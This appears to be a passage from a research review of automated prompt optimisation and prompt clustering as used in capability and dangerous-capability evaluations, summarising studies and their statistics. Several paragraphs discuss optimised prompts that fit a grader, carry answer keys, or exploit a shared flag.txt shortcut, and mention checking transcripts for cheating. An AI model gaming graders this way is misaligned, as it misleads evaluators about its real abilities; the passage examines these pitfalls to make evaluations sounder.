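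GEPA did no better on MMLU-Pro as a whole. Its prompts scored below plain step-by-step prompting for four of the six models, by 11 points for Qwen3 4B. *MAGE* (2026), which introduces a competing optimiser, treats overfitting as a built-in risk of any method that rewrites prompts from a small sample of failures. A prompt writer who sees three failed chemistry questions and no failed law questions will tend to add advice about chemistry, which is then included in the prompt for every law question too.

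*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analysed many optimised prompts and found that edits that made a prompt more complex were associated with lower scores in mathematics and in questions that combine several facts. Edits that asked for step-by-step work were associated with higher scores in logical and sequential reasoning. The analysis was observational, so it can't show that the edits caused these differences. If they did, an edit that raises a global prompt's score on one group of tasks may lower its score on another.

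### Rankings before and after optimisation

Sadjoli and colleagues, at SAP and Stanford, asked whether optimising the prompt changes which model scores highest. They tested five models from 2024, whose names they withheld, on three public datasets and five of SAP's own, including database queries and questions about product documentation. For each model and dataset, they used the optimiser TextGrad, in which GPT-4o criticised the current instruction and proposed a new one. TextGrad kept the new instruction only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation examples.

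They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of models that stay in the same order, subtracts the pairs that swap, and divides by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The mean over the eight datasets was 0.23, so of the ten pairs that five models make, about six kept their order and four swapped on average. Values ranged from 0.95 on a simple task of sorting user requests to −0.40 on questions for a business consultant. When the team also optimised demonstrations on the three public datasets, the mean was 0.36.

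These figures probably overstate how much the prompt matters. If two models score 81.0 and 81.2 percent, a trivial change can reverse their order, and one such swap among five models lowers tau by 0.2. Sadjoli and colleagues didn't repeat any search, so nobody knows how much the rankings would have changed between two runs of the same optimiser. They also tested no reasoning models, and outsiders can't check the results for the anonymous models.

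For a danger threshold, how high the scores go matters more than how the models rank. The best score on every dataset was higher after optimisation than before, by 6.9 percent for the product documentation, but some individual models got worse. An evaluator therefore has good reason to keep the original prompt as a candidate and compare it with the optimised one on held-out tasks.

### Searching with only a total score

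MIPROv2 and GEPA need results for individual tasks, but an outside tester may return only one overall score per prompt, for instance because the questions are secret. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReElicit, an optimiser for such cases. A language model uses the prompts and scores so far to list a few features that might explain the differences in score, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer format. It then rates each prompt from 0 to 1 on every feature. A statistical model predicts scores from these ratings and selects a promising new combination of ratings, and the language model writes a prompt to match.

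Lin and colleagues tested ReElicit on ten tasks, with Llama 3.1 8B answering the questions. Each search evaluated 30 prompts and was repeated with up to 30 random seeds. ReElicit was the best method, or statistically tied with the best, on all ten tasks. On true-or-false logic expressions it reached 76.8 percent, against 71.9 for the next method. On MMLU, the most varied task, with questions from 57 subjects, the simplest method scored slightly higher than ReElicit, 59.5 percent to 57.1, although the difference is within the noise. That method sampled prompts from a language model without using earlier scores. All these results are the best of 30 scores on the same questions that guided the search, so selection bias raises them.

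ReElicit is also intended for other uses, such as lowering the rate of safety incidents in a deployed product. An incident rate measures what a model tends to do, while accuracy on logic problems measures what it can do, so results from varied prompts have to be interpreted differently in each case. If one rewording in ten makes a model flatter its user, flattery is fairly rare, but a model that writes a working exploit under one rewording in ten can still write it, and an attacker will use that wording. Experiments on how wording affects honesty or flattery therefore don't show that a capability score is too low.

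Even in accuracy tests, "prompt variation" can mean very different changes. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares five versions of each prompt. For reasoning questions, one version asks for only the letter of the answer, while another lets the model think step by step for up to 256 tokens. A gap in accuracy between those two would mostly measure the benefit of written reasoning rather than the effect of rewording, because only the second gives the model room to work through the question.

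### How much room is left on reasoning models

For models that already reason at length, a better prompt now seems to raise scores only slightly on short-answer questions if the original prompt is competent and makes the answer format clear. There was an early hint of this in the HELM study, where the best method raised o3 Mini's average by 2.3 points, compared with 12.6 for Qwen3 4B, and neither optimiser beat the plain DSPy template.

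More recently, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on eight models, three times each, in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They used 559 chess puzzles for the search and another 559 for the final score. The starting prompt was a single sentence asking for the best move. Four models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. The largest gain was 7.6 points, from 26.3 to 33.9 percent, for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

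OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 showed no significant gain from any of the six optimisers, though both started at about 32 percent and had plenty of puzzles left to solve. They were also the only two of the eight models that wrote long replies, averaging about 1,500 and 8,200 tokens. The five other models that generate text answered in about 15 tokens, and three of those improved. Two models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the HELM result that prompts matter less once a model writes out its reasoning. Prompts could still lower scores, as when one optimiser that only adds demonstrations cut Luna's by 8.5 points.

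A null result from one optimiser is weak evidence that no better prompt exists. GEPA raised Flash Lite's score by only 0.7 points, while an optimiser called SIMBA produced the 7.6-point gain. An evaluator who had tried only GEPA might have concluded that the starting prompt was good enough. Some overall gains also hid losses. GEPA raised Qwen3.8 27B's score by 2 points overall but lowered it by 0.8 points on one band of medium-difficulty puzzles.

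The starting prompt also matters, because a one-sentence instruction leaves an optimiser more to fix than a careful evaluator's prompt would. *ESPO* (2026), another paper by a rival method's developers, started GEPA from instructions that already described the task, the output format and known pitfalls. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering, GEPA kept lengthening the prompts with new rules, but accuracy stagnated.

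When reasoning models do gain from prompt optimisation, it is often because the new prompt clarifies what the grader accepts. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA significantly improved a DeepSeek reasoning model's score on mathematics problems. The new prompt told the model to output only the final answer and give exact values instead of decimals. These rules turned near-misses into matches with the answer key, so at least part of the gain came from fixing the measurement rather than better mathematics.

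In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) conclude from results like this that a prompt can correct errors of format and interpretation, but can't supply knowledge that a model lacks or make up for a token limit that cuts off its answer. When they limited replies to 150 tokens, all six ways of choosing a prompt left the score near the bottom of the scale. On 190 GPQA questions, qwen3.8-flash scored between 85.3 and 86.8 percent under five approaches, and GEPA tried 28 rewrites without accepting one. The GPQA result supports the claim about knowledge but doesn't prove it, because a better search might have found a better prompt.

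Yang and Li's most striking gain was with gpt-6 on a financial analysis task with only 20 test examples, where GEPA raised the score from 0.70 to 0.84 (another passage in the paper gives 0.89). Part of the new prompt restated the grader's scoring rules, which GEPA had derived from feedback on failures. When Yang and Li deleted that part, the score fell to 0.81. So 0.03 of the 0.14 gain came from fitting the grader, and the rest seems to have come from clearer instructions about the calculations. An optimiser in a dangerous-capability evaluation could exploit a grader in the same way, and the evaluator would have to read the winning prompt to notice.

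Yang and Li also found that the same prompt scored 87 percent on GPQA one day and 65 percent two days later, apparently because the provider had changed how it served the model. This drop was larger than any gain they got from changing the prompt. Comparing prompts on different days can therefore show a large gain or loss that has nothing to do with the prompts.

Reasoning models can still fail badly under an unsuitable prompt. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find instructions that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt mixed trivia about honey and dolphins into the formatting instructions, and accuracy fell from 76 to 10 percent. Most replies ended with the placeholder copied from the instructions instead of an answer. An evaluator is unlikely to write such a prompt by accident, but the result shows how far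 a score can fall for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability.

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks that a model finishes in one reply. Optimising the prompt may help more on long agentic tasks, because the prompt can affect many decisions. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) comes closest to testing this, with an agent that searches for information and writes reports. GEPA raised the agent's reward by 0.20 on the 24 tasks used to choose the prompt. On 500 held-out tasks about other topics, it raised the reward by 0.079, which is a clear improvement but only about 40% of the gain on the development tasks.

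## Experiments that group tasks and give each group its own prompt

The optimisers described so far return one prompt. Several research teams have built methods that produce a set of prompts and pick one for each new input, as an evaluator with one prompt per group of tasks would. Nearly all of these methods divide the questions within a single benchmark task, such as arithmetic word problems. Tasks in a mixed suite differ from each other much more than those questions do, so separate prompts could help more there, but these experiments don't test that.

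### How Mixture-of-Prompts works

Wang and colleagues call their algorithm Mixture-of-Prompts. It starts from solved examples of one task and builds its prompts in six steps:

1. An embedding model converts the question in each solved example into a list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings get similar lists, so the distance between two lists measures how alike the questions are.
2. K-means clustering sorts the examples into groups. It starts with a few centre points, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
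3. The examples in each group become the demonstrations in that group's prompt.
4. For each group, a language model reads solved examples from the other groups and writes candidate instructions.
5. The algorithm assigns each validation question to the group with the nearest centre. It tries the group's candidate instructions, together with the group's demonstrations, on those questions only, and keeps the best instruction.
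6. When a new question arrives, the algorithm finds the nearest centre and uses that group's prompt.

Adding clusters always brings the examples closer to their centres, so minimising distance alone would give one cluster per example. Wang and colleagues therefore add a penalty of 0.02 per cluster to the total squared distance and choose the number of clusters with the lowest sum. For example, if the total squared distance is 0.30 with four clusters, 0.27 with five and 0.26 with six, the sums are 0.38, 0.37 and 0.38, so the algorithm uses five.

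The rationale for writing a group's instruction from other groups' examples is that the prompt already contains the group's own examples, so an instruction derived from them would mostly repeat what they show. Other groups' examples may suggest general advice that the group's own examples lack.

The case for grouping by similarity comes from a theory that Han and colleagues published in 2023. It treats a model's answer to a question x as a weighted average of the answers yⱼ in its demonstrations,

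ŷ = Σⱼ yⱼ K(x, xⱼ) / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ),

where K(x, xⱼ) is large when x resembles the demonstration's question xⱼ. If that is roughly right, a prompt loses little by leaving out dissimilar demonstrations, because they would have had little weight anyway. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can't explain why the order of the demonstrations also affects a model's answers.

### A large headline gain and a small average one

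Wang and colleagues tested Mixture-of-Prompts on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, which is far weaker than current models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. They compared it with six alternatives. Several used APE, an older optimiser that has a language model guess instructions from solved examples and then keeps the one that scores best. Each method could try 20 candidate instructions in total, so Mixture-of-Prompts had to split its 20 among its clusters.

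Mixture-of-Prompts had an average win rate of 81 percent against the six alternatives. On the 19 tasks in Wang and colleagues' main results, it averaged 52.7 percent, compared with 41.4 percent for a single APE instruction with randomly chosen demonstrations.

That 11-point gap is much larger than the average gain over the same alternative, which is about 3 points across the 56 tasks in Wang and colleagues' full results. (They describe their experiments as covering 50 tasks.) The average mixes accuracy on some tasks with a word-overlap score on others. If we count any gap below one point as a tie, as they suggest, Mixture-of-Prompts won on 24 tasks, lost on 13 and tied on 19.

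The gains were concentrated in a few tasks. The largest, about 30 points, was on a task where the model has to say what a few items have in common, such as Python, Cobol and C. The examples for that task fell into natural groups, and one group's prompt dealt only with celebrities. On a task that asks for the largest animal in a list, the groups hardly differed and the method brought no improvement. On film recommendation, the method only equalled the single APE instruction with random demonstrations, although Wang and colleagues name that task as a success because each group covered a different kind of film.

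On ten reasoning tasks, Mixture-of-Prompts averaged 61.3 percent, and a method that picks the most similar demonstrations for each question averaged 60.5 percent. The per-question method is closer to giving each task its own prompt. Tailoring the demonstrations to each question brought no visible advantage over tailoring them to a group.

### Demonstrations, instructions and grouping

Mixture-of-Prompts changes several things at once, so its total gain doesn't show how much grouping contributes. Wang and colleagues ran ablations on three tasks, replacing one part of the method at a time to see how much it mattered. The tasks were naming the branch of mathematics a problem belongs to, picking out the animals in a list of words, and naming what several items have in common. The first row below is calculated by subtracting the reported gains from the method's scores.

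| Version | Branch of mathematics | Animals | Common category | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction, random demonstrations | 76 | 68 | 29 | 58 |
| Random clusters, separate instructions | 89 | 74 | 36 | 66 |
| Similar clusters, one shared instruction | 94 | 71 | 52 | 72 |
| Similar clusters, separate instructions | 95 | 88 | 59 | 81 |

With the same instruction for every cluster, switching from random to clustered demonstrations raised the average score by about 14 points. Giving each cluster its own instruction added another 8. So on these tasks, more of the gain came from showing the model examples that resembled the question than from tailoring the instruction to each cluster.

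The evidence for the separate instructions is also weaker. Wang and colleagues ran each version three times and report standard deviations. If we treat the runs as independent, the gain from using similar clusters instead of random ones is about 5, 3 and 9 times its standard error on the three tasks. The gain from separate instructions is about 1, 3 and 2 times its standard error, so only the result on the animal task supports it much. These ratios are rough because three runs are too few to measure variation well. For example, two parts of the results report standard deviations of 0.4 and 4.2 for the same set-up on the common-category task.

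The last two rows also differ in how the instructions were chosen, not only in whether they were shared or separate. The search for the shared instruction ignored the demonstrations that would later accompany it, whereas Mixture-of-Prompts chose each separate instruction with its demonstrations already in the prompt. Some of the 8 points may therefore come from matching an instruction to its demonstrations, which MIPROv2 can do for a single prompt. None of the six main alternatives was a single prompt with instruction and demonstrations chosen together, so the experiment doesn't compare clustered prompts with the best global prompt.

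Similar demonstrations may raise scores by giving away the answer. In the mathematics task, questions about solving an equation all have the answer "algebra". If the clustering puts them together, nearly every demonstration in that prompt has the correct answer for the next equation, and the model can score well by copying it. Wang and colleagues don't test for this, so it's unclear how much it contributed. Solved hacking exercises can also give away a shared flaw, so an evaluator would have to rule out this effect before treating such a gain as better elicitation.

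The three tasks also had some of the largest gains in the study, at 19, 20 and 30 points over a single instruction with random demonstrations. Grouping and instructions could contribute quite differently on the many tasks where the total gain was close to zero.

### Other ways to group and route

Three other teams tested clustered prompts against a version of their own method that used only one prompt or one way of choosing demonstrations:

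- Petridis, Wedin and colleagues (2024), in *Constitutional Experts*, worked on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a comment is hateful or a statement false. They sorted the training texts into two or three clusters and gave each cluster a prompt made up of rules. A new text went to the nearest cluster.
- Fang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *CDW-CoT*, divided questions on common sense, mathematics and symbol manipulation into three to seven clusters per benchmark. Their method learned which demonstrations worked best for each cluster, and blended the clusters' preferences for each new question.
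- Do, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Prompt Selection for Large Language Models*, divided mathematics problems into ten clusters and generated three prompts from each. They then trained a small language model to pick one of the 30 prompts for each new problem.

The gains below are averages over each team's benchmarks. The scores measure different things on different models, so they show only whether clustering helped within each study.

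| Study | How a new input gets its prompt | Average gain over one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Nearest cluster | about 3 points |
| Petridis and colleagues | Nearest cluster | 1.5 points |
| Fang and colleagues | Nearest cluster | 0.2 points |
| Fang and colleagues | Blend of all clusters | 5.2 points |
| Do and colleagues | Trained selector | 2.4 points |

The simplest rule, sending each input to the nearest cluster, gained little in all three studies that tried it. In the cleanest comparison, by Fang and colleagues, LLaMA 2 13B averaged 60.9 percent over six benchmarks without clusters and 61.1 percent with nearest-cluster routing. Routing lowered the score on a common-sense benchmark by 7 points and raised it on a set of algebra problems by 5 points, but the algebra gain was only two more correct answers out of 39. The result could mean that the router often picked the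 wrong cluster, which would put it close to the break-even accuracy, or that the clusters hardly needed different demonstrations.

Blending did better, averaging 66.2 percent. For each question, the method weights every cluster in proportion to exp(−d/0.3), where d is the question's distance from the cluster's centre. With only two clusters, at distances 0.5 and 0.8, the weights are 73 and 27 percent. The method then draws four to six demonstrations from a shared pool of 40, using the weighted average of the clusters' preferences. A question between two clusters can therefore get demonstrations suited to both.

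This is some evidence against rigid boundaries between groups, but the size of the gain is doubtful. Fang and colleagues varied the pool size and chose 40, and their reported score for that size on one benchmark matches their final test score. They therefore seem to have compared settings on the test questions, which would introduce selection bias. Most of their headline gain of 25 points also doesn't come from clustering. The gain is measured against hand-written demonstrations, and searching for good demonstrations without clustering still produces about 20 of the 25 points.

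Petridis and colleagues added the same clusters to three optimisers, which helps to show whether clustering works in general. They measured F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hateful comments a model catches with the share of the comments it flags that are hateful. Average F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.75 for their own optimiser and from 0.67 to 0.70 for ProTeGi, but stayed at 0.50 for PromptBreeder.

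Petridis and colleagues nevertheless report a 2.9 percent improvement for PromptBreeder, probably because they averaged the percentage changes on each benchmark. By that measure, a rise from 0.12 to 0.15 on one benchmark (25 percent) outweighs a fall from 0.68 to 0.56 on another (18 percent), although the fall is four times as large in absolute terms. Each cluster also had its own search, so the clustered versions probably tried two to three times as many prompts, which may explain part of the small gain for the other two optimisers.

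Do and colleagues trained a selector to choose a prompt for each problem, and used clusters only to make the prompts varied. The selector can choose a prompt from any cluster, so it doesn't depend on the problem being near the right cluster centre. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, one fixed prompt averaged 78.4 percent on three benchmarks and the selector averaged 80.8. When the team generated the prompts without clusters, the selector averaged only 77.6, so choosing a prompt for each problem helped only when the prompts differed in useful ways. The team's headline scores are higher, but they use a majority vote over the answers from five prompts, so a fair comparison would also give the fixed prompt five attempts.

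Do and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write a new prompt for every problem. This averaged 68.5 percent, compared with 77.3 percent when the model got the problem with no added prompt. Writing a prompt for each task can lower the score considerably when nobody checks whether the prompts work.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none reasons at length before answering, as current models do. Optimising a single prompt now tends to bring smaller gains on short questions, so clustering may also bring smaller gains.

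### Methods that use clusters to build one prompt

Some recent optimisers use clustering during the search but produce a single prompt for all inputs. They belong with the global-prompt methods, although their names and descriptions can suggest otherwise.

*C-MOP* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses clusters to decide which mistakes an optimiser should learn from. In each round, the method runs the current prompt on 128 questions and groups the results into 14 clusters. It takes more examples from clusters with high error rates. From each cluster it selects typical failures, typical successes, and pairs of very similar questions where the model got one right and one wrong. A language model uses these examples to criticise the prompt. The method also clusters the criticisms, giving less weight to older ones, so that recurring criticisms outweigh one-off ones. It then rewrites the prompt, keeping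 a single prompt for all clusters.

One experiment by Yan and colleagues comes close to testing a global prompt on a mixed task set. BIG-Bench Hard contains 23 kinds of reasoning task, including tracking objects, interpreting ambiguous sentences and sorting words. Many optimisers write a separate prompt for each kind, but they searched for one prompt for all of them. Accuracy rose from 81.7 to 86.2 percent with a version of Qwen3, an open model. When they selected the examples at random instead of by cluster, the optimised prompt reached 83.2 percent.

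So one prompt can improve the average over quite varied tasks, at least when all are short questions with checkable answers. An average over 23 tasks can still hide losses on some. The published scores for separate prompts mostly come from other models, so they don't show how much Yan and colleagues lost by using a single prompt. One of their results may reflect conflict between tasks. Adding typical successes to the failures raised the score on a fact-checking benchmark by about a point and lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by about as much. Yan and colleagues suspect that the successes skewed the prompt towards a few of the 23 tasks, although differences this small could also be chance.

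*ClusterFewshot* (Bar Haim, Katz and Wolf, 2026) groups solved examples by similarity, as Mixture-of-Prompts does, but uses the groups to choose one set of demonstrations for every new question, so it has no router. It scores each example by how well the model does when that example is the only demonstration. It then builds two sets, one from the highest-scoring examples overall and one from the highest-scoring example in each group, and keeps whichever does better on the validation questions.

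They compared this fixed set with a changing set, made up of the examples in the same pool that were most similar to each question. With Qwen2.5 7B, the fixed set scored 87.8 percent on school mathematics and the changing set 84.7. On questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia passages, the scores were 46.3 and 42.7. This looks like the reverse of Wang and colleagues' result, where similar demonstrations helped a great deal. One possible explanation is that similar mathematics problems have different numerical answers, so the model can't copy those answers as it could copy the word "algebra". A third benchmark, on iris flowers, doesn't fit this explanation. Flowers with similar measurements usually belong to the same species, yet the fixed set still scored higher, at 83.3 percent to 76.7. But the test had only 50 flowers, so the difference is three or four flowers.

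Bar Haim and colleagues also tested an agent that searched Wikipedia over up to 20 steps. Without demonstrations, it answered 24.5 percent of the questions correctly. Demonstrations chosen by their method raised this to 45.9 percent, compared with 45.0 percent for random search and 44.8 percent for MIPROv2. The differences between the three methods are smaller than the variation between runs. For this agent, having demonstrations mattered much more than how the optimiser chose them. Some of the improvement may come from the agent learning how to finish, because the test counted a run as wrong if the agent reached the step limit without issuing a final command.

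### No direct comparison in dangerous-capability evaluations

No published study appears to compare separate prompts for each task group with a single prompt for all tasks in an evaluation of hacking, biology, AI research or autonomy (a model's ability to act for long periods without human help), though developers may have done this internally. The teams discussed here used ordinary benchmarks, and their results don't carry over easily to dangerous-capability evaluations.

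The most obvious difference is the number of tasks. Fang and colleagues had between 65 and 584 validation questions for each benchmark. Suppose a hacking suite has 40 exercises, ten of each of four kinds, and the evaluator keeps half of each kind for the final score. That leaves five exercises of each kind for choosing its prompt. If a prompt's true success rate is 50%, its measured score on five exercises has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, compared with 11 on all 20 development exercises.

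Each run also takes far more computation. With ten clusters, the whole search for Mixture-of-Prompts took under a minute. Trying 20 prompts once on each of the 20 hacking exercises would take 400 runs. If every run used 30 million tokens, the smallest budget at which any model completed AISI's simulated network attack, the search would use 12 billion tokens. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the evaluator would want several runs of each prompt on each exercise.

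Grouping the exercises need not require more runs. If every group is tested with the same 20 candidate prompts, the evaluator can use the same 400 results to find the best prompt overall and the best one for each group. More runs are needed only when the evaluator writes extra candidates for particular groups. The main problem is that the evaluator has so few exercises in each group on which to base the choice of prompt.

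Each extra prompt also produces more results to score and more transcripts to check. A program can score a multiple-choice answer almost instantly, but an expert may need hours to judge a laboratory plan or a research project. Someone has to read at least some of the transcripts to find refusals, broken tools and cheating.

The demonstrations in Mixture-of-Prompts produced the largest gains, but they are also the hardest part to copy. They were short questions with short answers, so a prompt could hold many of them. A solved hacking exercise may be a record of hundreds of commands, and a few of these could fill much of a model's context window. An evaluator would probably have to rely more on separate instructions for each group, which Wang and colleagues' ablations support less strongly.

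The evaluator already knows whether a task is a biology question or a hacking exercise, so they can assign the prompt by hand. This is a realistic use of the model, because an attacker also knows what they are trying to do and can choose a prompt the same way. Assigning prompts by hand requires no embedding model and avoids most of the routing errors that may have held back the nearest-cluster methods. Labels can still mislead within a field, for instance when an exercise filed under web security depends on breaking a cipher.

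An evaluator who has already tried several prompts on every task could use those results for a first comparison, choosing the global and clustered prompts on half the tasks and scoring both on the rest. A clear answer would require a large suite. Suppose clustered prompts turn failure into success on 20 percent of held-out tasks and success into failure on 10 percent, for a net gain of 10 points. With 20 held-out tasks, the standard error of that gain is about 12 points. The evaluator would need nearly 120 held-out tasks for the gain to be twice its standard error.

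## Transfer tests: do the gains hold on new kinds of task?

A gain on held-out tasks may still depend on something those tasks share with the tuning tasks. Evaluators usually make a held-out set by randomly splitting one pool of tasks, so both parts have the same authors, wording, topics and answer format. The split can expose a prompt that won by luck or memorised particular tasks, but a prompt fitted to any of these shared features will do well on both parts.

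Suppose every exercise in a hacking suite stores its secret in a file called flag.txt. After a few runs, an optimiser could add advice to the prompt to search for that file first. This would raise scores on the held-out exercises too, but the model would be no better at breaking into systems, and the advice would not help it on a real network.

### Harder puzzles and new topics

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, call this fault prompt distributional overfitting. An overfitted prompt still works on held-out examples from the same source but does worse on harder or slightly different ones. In their object-counting example, a rule to list every item before counting helps with any list, while a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables helps only with lists that contain tomatoes.

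One study optimised prompts on two kinds of logic puzzle with three objects and tested them on versions with five and seven. It also optimised prompts on one set of school mathematics problems and tested them on two others. The baseline was a plain request for step-by-step reasoning. TextGrad, the optimiser that Sadjoli and colleagues used for their model rankings, produced prompts that scored below this baseline in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and test set, and above it in seven. With Phi-3.5 Mini on five-object deduction puzzles, TextGrad's prompts scored 46 percent and the baseline scored 57 percent.

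Fu and colleagues' optimiser discards advice that seems to apply only to particular examples. Its prompts averaged 70.6 percent over the 24 combinations, compared with 65.1 for TextGrad and 66.0 for the plain request. This suggests that narrow rules caused part of the loss. But the team ran the search with one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and tested the prompts on four others, so the change of model could also explain some of the loss.

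A stricter split keeps whole topics out of the tuning tasks. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* used this kind of split, and the agent kept less than half of its gain on new topics. The researchers attribute the loss mainly to choosing the best of a few prompts on only 24 tasks with a noisy grader. Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were an answer key for the training questions, but when the researchers tested the prompt on those same questions, the key didn't increase the reward. An evaluator who finds memorised answers in a prompt therefore can't assume that they raised the score.

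The part of the gain that carried over came from general advice on how to research and cite, and a hand-written version of that advice produced most of the same gain. The optimiser also needed separate feedback on each aspect of a citation, such as whether the source supported the claim. When it received only a total score, its prompts did worse on new topics than the starting prompt. Outside testers who return only one overall score per prompt could cause the same problem.

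### Mixture-of-Prompts on distant questions

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct transfer test of clustered prompts. They used an embedding model to divide each task's questions into two clusters, then built the prompts from one cluster and tested them on the other. Mixture-of-Prompts chooses a prompt for each question using the same embedding model, so every test question was far, by that model's measure, from the examples used to build any of the prompts.

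The table shows percentage scores on the three tasks from the ablations. On each task, the best single-prompt method is whichever of six alternatives scored highest.

| Test questions | Method | Branch of mathematics | Animals | Common category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split | One instruction, random demonstrations | 76 | 68 | 29 |
| Ordinary split | Mixture-of-Prompts | 95 | 88 | 59 |
| Distant cluster | One instruction, random demonstrations | 44 | 61 | 38 |
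| Distant cluster | Best single-prompt method | 48 | 62 | 44 |
| Distant cluster | Mixture-of-Prompts | 68 | 60 | 46 |

On the distant questions, Mixture-of-Prompts led the best single-prompt method by 20 points on the mathematics task and 2 points on the common-category task, but trailed it by 2 points on the animal task. The animal result contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that their method consistently beat the others. With three runs per method, the 20-point lead is about 2.7 times its standard error, while the 2-point differences could easily be due to chance.

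The average advantage over one instruction with random demonstrations fell from about 23 points on the ordinary split to about 10 on the distant cluster, and most of the remaining advantage came from the mathematics task. So on the other two tasks, most of the benefit seems to have depended on test questions that resembled the demonstrations.

It isn't clear why the mathematics gain held up. The model scored only 9 percent on that task with an instruction alone, and 44 percent when random demonstrations were added. Perhaps it mainly needed to see which names for the branches of mathematics the grader accepts, and the clustered demonstrations showed this better than the random ones. The gain would then be a real improvement on this task but weak evidence of mathematical ability.

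Even the distant questions belonged to the same task and had the same kind of answer. Tuning prompts on web hacking and then testing network hacking is a larger change.

### From one task to another

*Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) took prompts from one task in a simple game and tested them on others. The tasks included fetching objects, placing one object next to another, and opening doors. Prompts from the more complex tasks transferred best, because they contained advice that every task needed, such as how to recover after getting lost. Prompts from the door task helped little on other tasks, and no other task's prompt improved door opening much.

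The failure on doors isn't evidence of surface fit, because using a key on a door is a separate skill in this game. Advice about that skill doesn't help in a task without doors, so an evaluator with a mixed suite might put general working habits, such as keeping notes and checking results, in a shared prompt and add specialised advice for each cluster of tasks.

Other evidence on moving prompts between tasks is mixed. When Yang and Li moved optimised prompts to a new task without further tuning, the prompts did at least as well as an unoptimised one. They also beat prompts from a new search on that task by as much as 0.79. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new search must have scored 0.21 or less, so that margin probably reflects a failed search more than a very good transferred prompt. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* reports that edits which help on one benchmark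 often fail to help on another. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that gains from optimised prompts on one safety-relevant ability transferred poorly to new types of instruction.

Poor transfer doesn't by itself mean the original score was too high, since an attacker can use whatever wording or layout works. The score is too high only if the prompt gave away answers or helped the model satisfy the grader without doing the task. The usual danger is that the evaluator reuses the prompt on other tasks, gets a low score, and concludes that the model lacks the ability.

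### From one model to another

Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, used a simplified version of GEPA, the optimiser that rewrites a prompt based on its failures. They ran the search with DeepSeek-V3.2 on two benchmarks, GPQA and a set of algebra problems that require formal proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. They then tested the final prompts on three other models against two hand-written prompts. They conclude that the gains often came from heuristics specific to DeepSeek, which they call "local" logic, and that these did not reliably carry over.

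Every score in the paper is a multiple of 1/36, so each test probably had 36 questions. On that assumption, the models answered this many correctly:

| Model | Algebra, better hand-written prompt | Algebra, GEPA prompt | GPQA, better hand-written prompt | GPQA, GEPA prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35 | 36 | 33 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 | 22 | 33 | 33 |
| GLM 5 | 35 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
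| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 18 | 30 | 29 |

Compared with the better hand-written prompt, DeepSeek gained one question on each benchmark, and most of the other differences were one question or none. The largest gain was four questions, on a model not used in the search. At a success rate of 50 percent, a score out of 36 has a standard deviation of three questions, so even that gain could be chance. These results are too noisy to show that the prompts exploited something specific to DeepSeek.

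The text of the final algebra prompt doesn't support the claim much either. A lot of it is information about Lean that any model could use, such as which proof commands fail on complex numbers. The prompt also contains a worked step for one particular pair of equations. Pandey and colleagues describe no separate test set, so some of the gain may come from problems the optimiser had already seen.

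Larger experiments found more transfer. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts with the small model Qwen3 8B and used them on GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average score on six benchmarks rose by 9 points. Running GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised the average by about 12 points, so the other model's prompts produced roughly three-quarters of that gain. But about half of the 9 points came from one benchmark, HotpotQA, where the score rose by nearly 28 points.

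In the chess experiments, Lesort and colleagues moved prompts between models 49 times. The score rose in 31 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. A prompt optimised for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 14.5 to 17.6 percent. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) also found that most prompts optimised with Qwen3 8B helped models from other families.

Whether part of a prompt carries over may depend on what it asks for. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) suggests that other models can use concrete checks, such as whether a programming function exists, more easily than a strategy that suited one model. The researchers did not test this hypothesis directly.

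An attacker who has a model can tune a prompt to it, so an evaluator measuring dangerous capabilities should do the same, even if the resulting prompt works only on that model. But reusing that prompt on a new model can lower the score, as happened in about a third of the chess transfers, so the evaluator should at least compare it with a plain prompt before relying on it.

### What clusters track

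Separate prompts help only if the clusters match differences in what the tasks need. Most of the methods discussed so far cluster tasks by text embeddings, which mainly reflect topic and wording. *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (Wu, Silwal and Zhang, 2026) checked how well such clusters match differences in model performance.

They wanted each cluster to have its own ranking of models. Their method uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every language model a strength θ and sets the probability that model j beats model i on a question at

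1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − θᵢ))).

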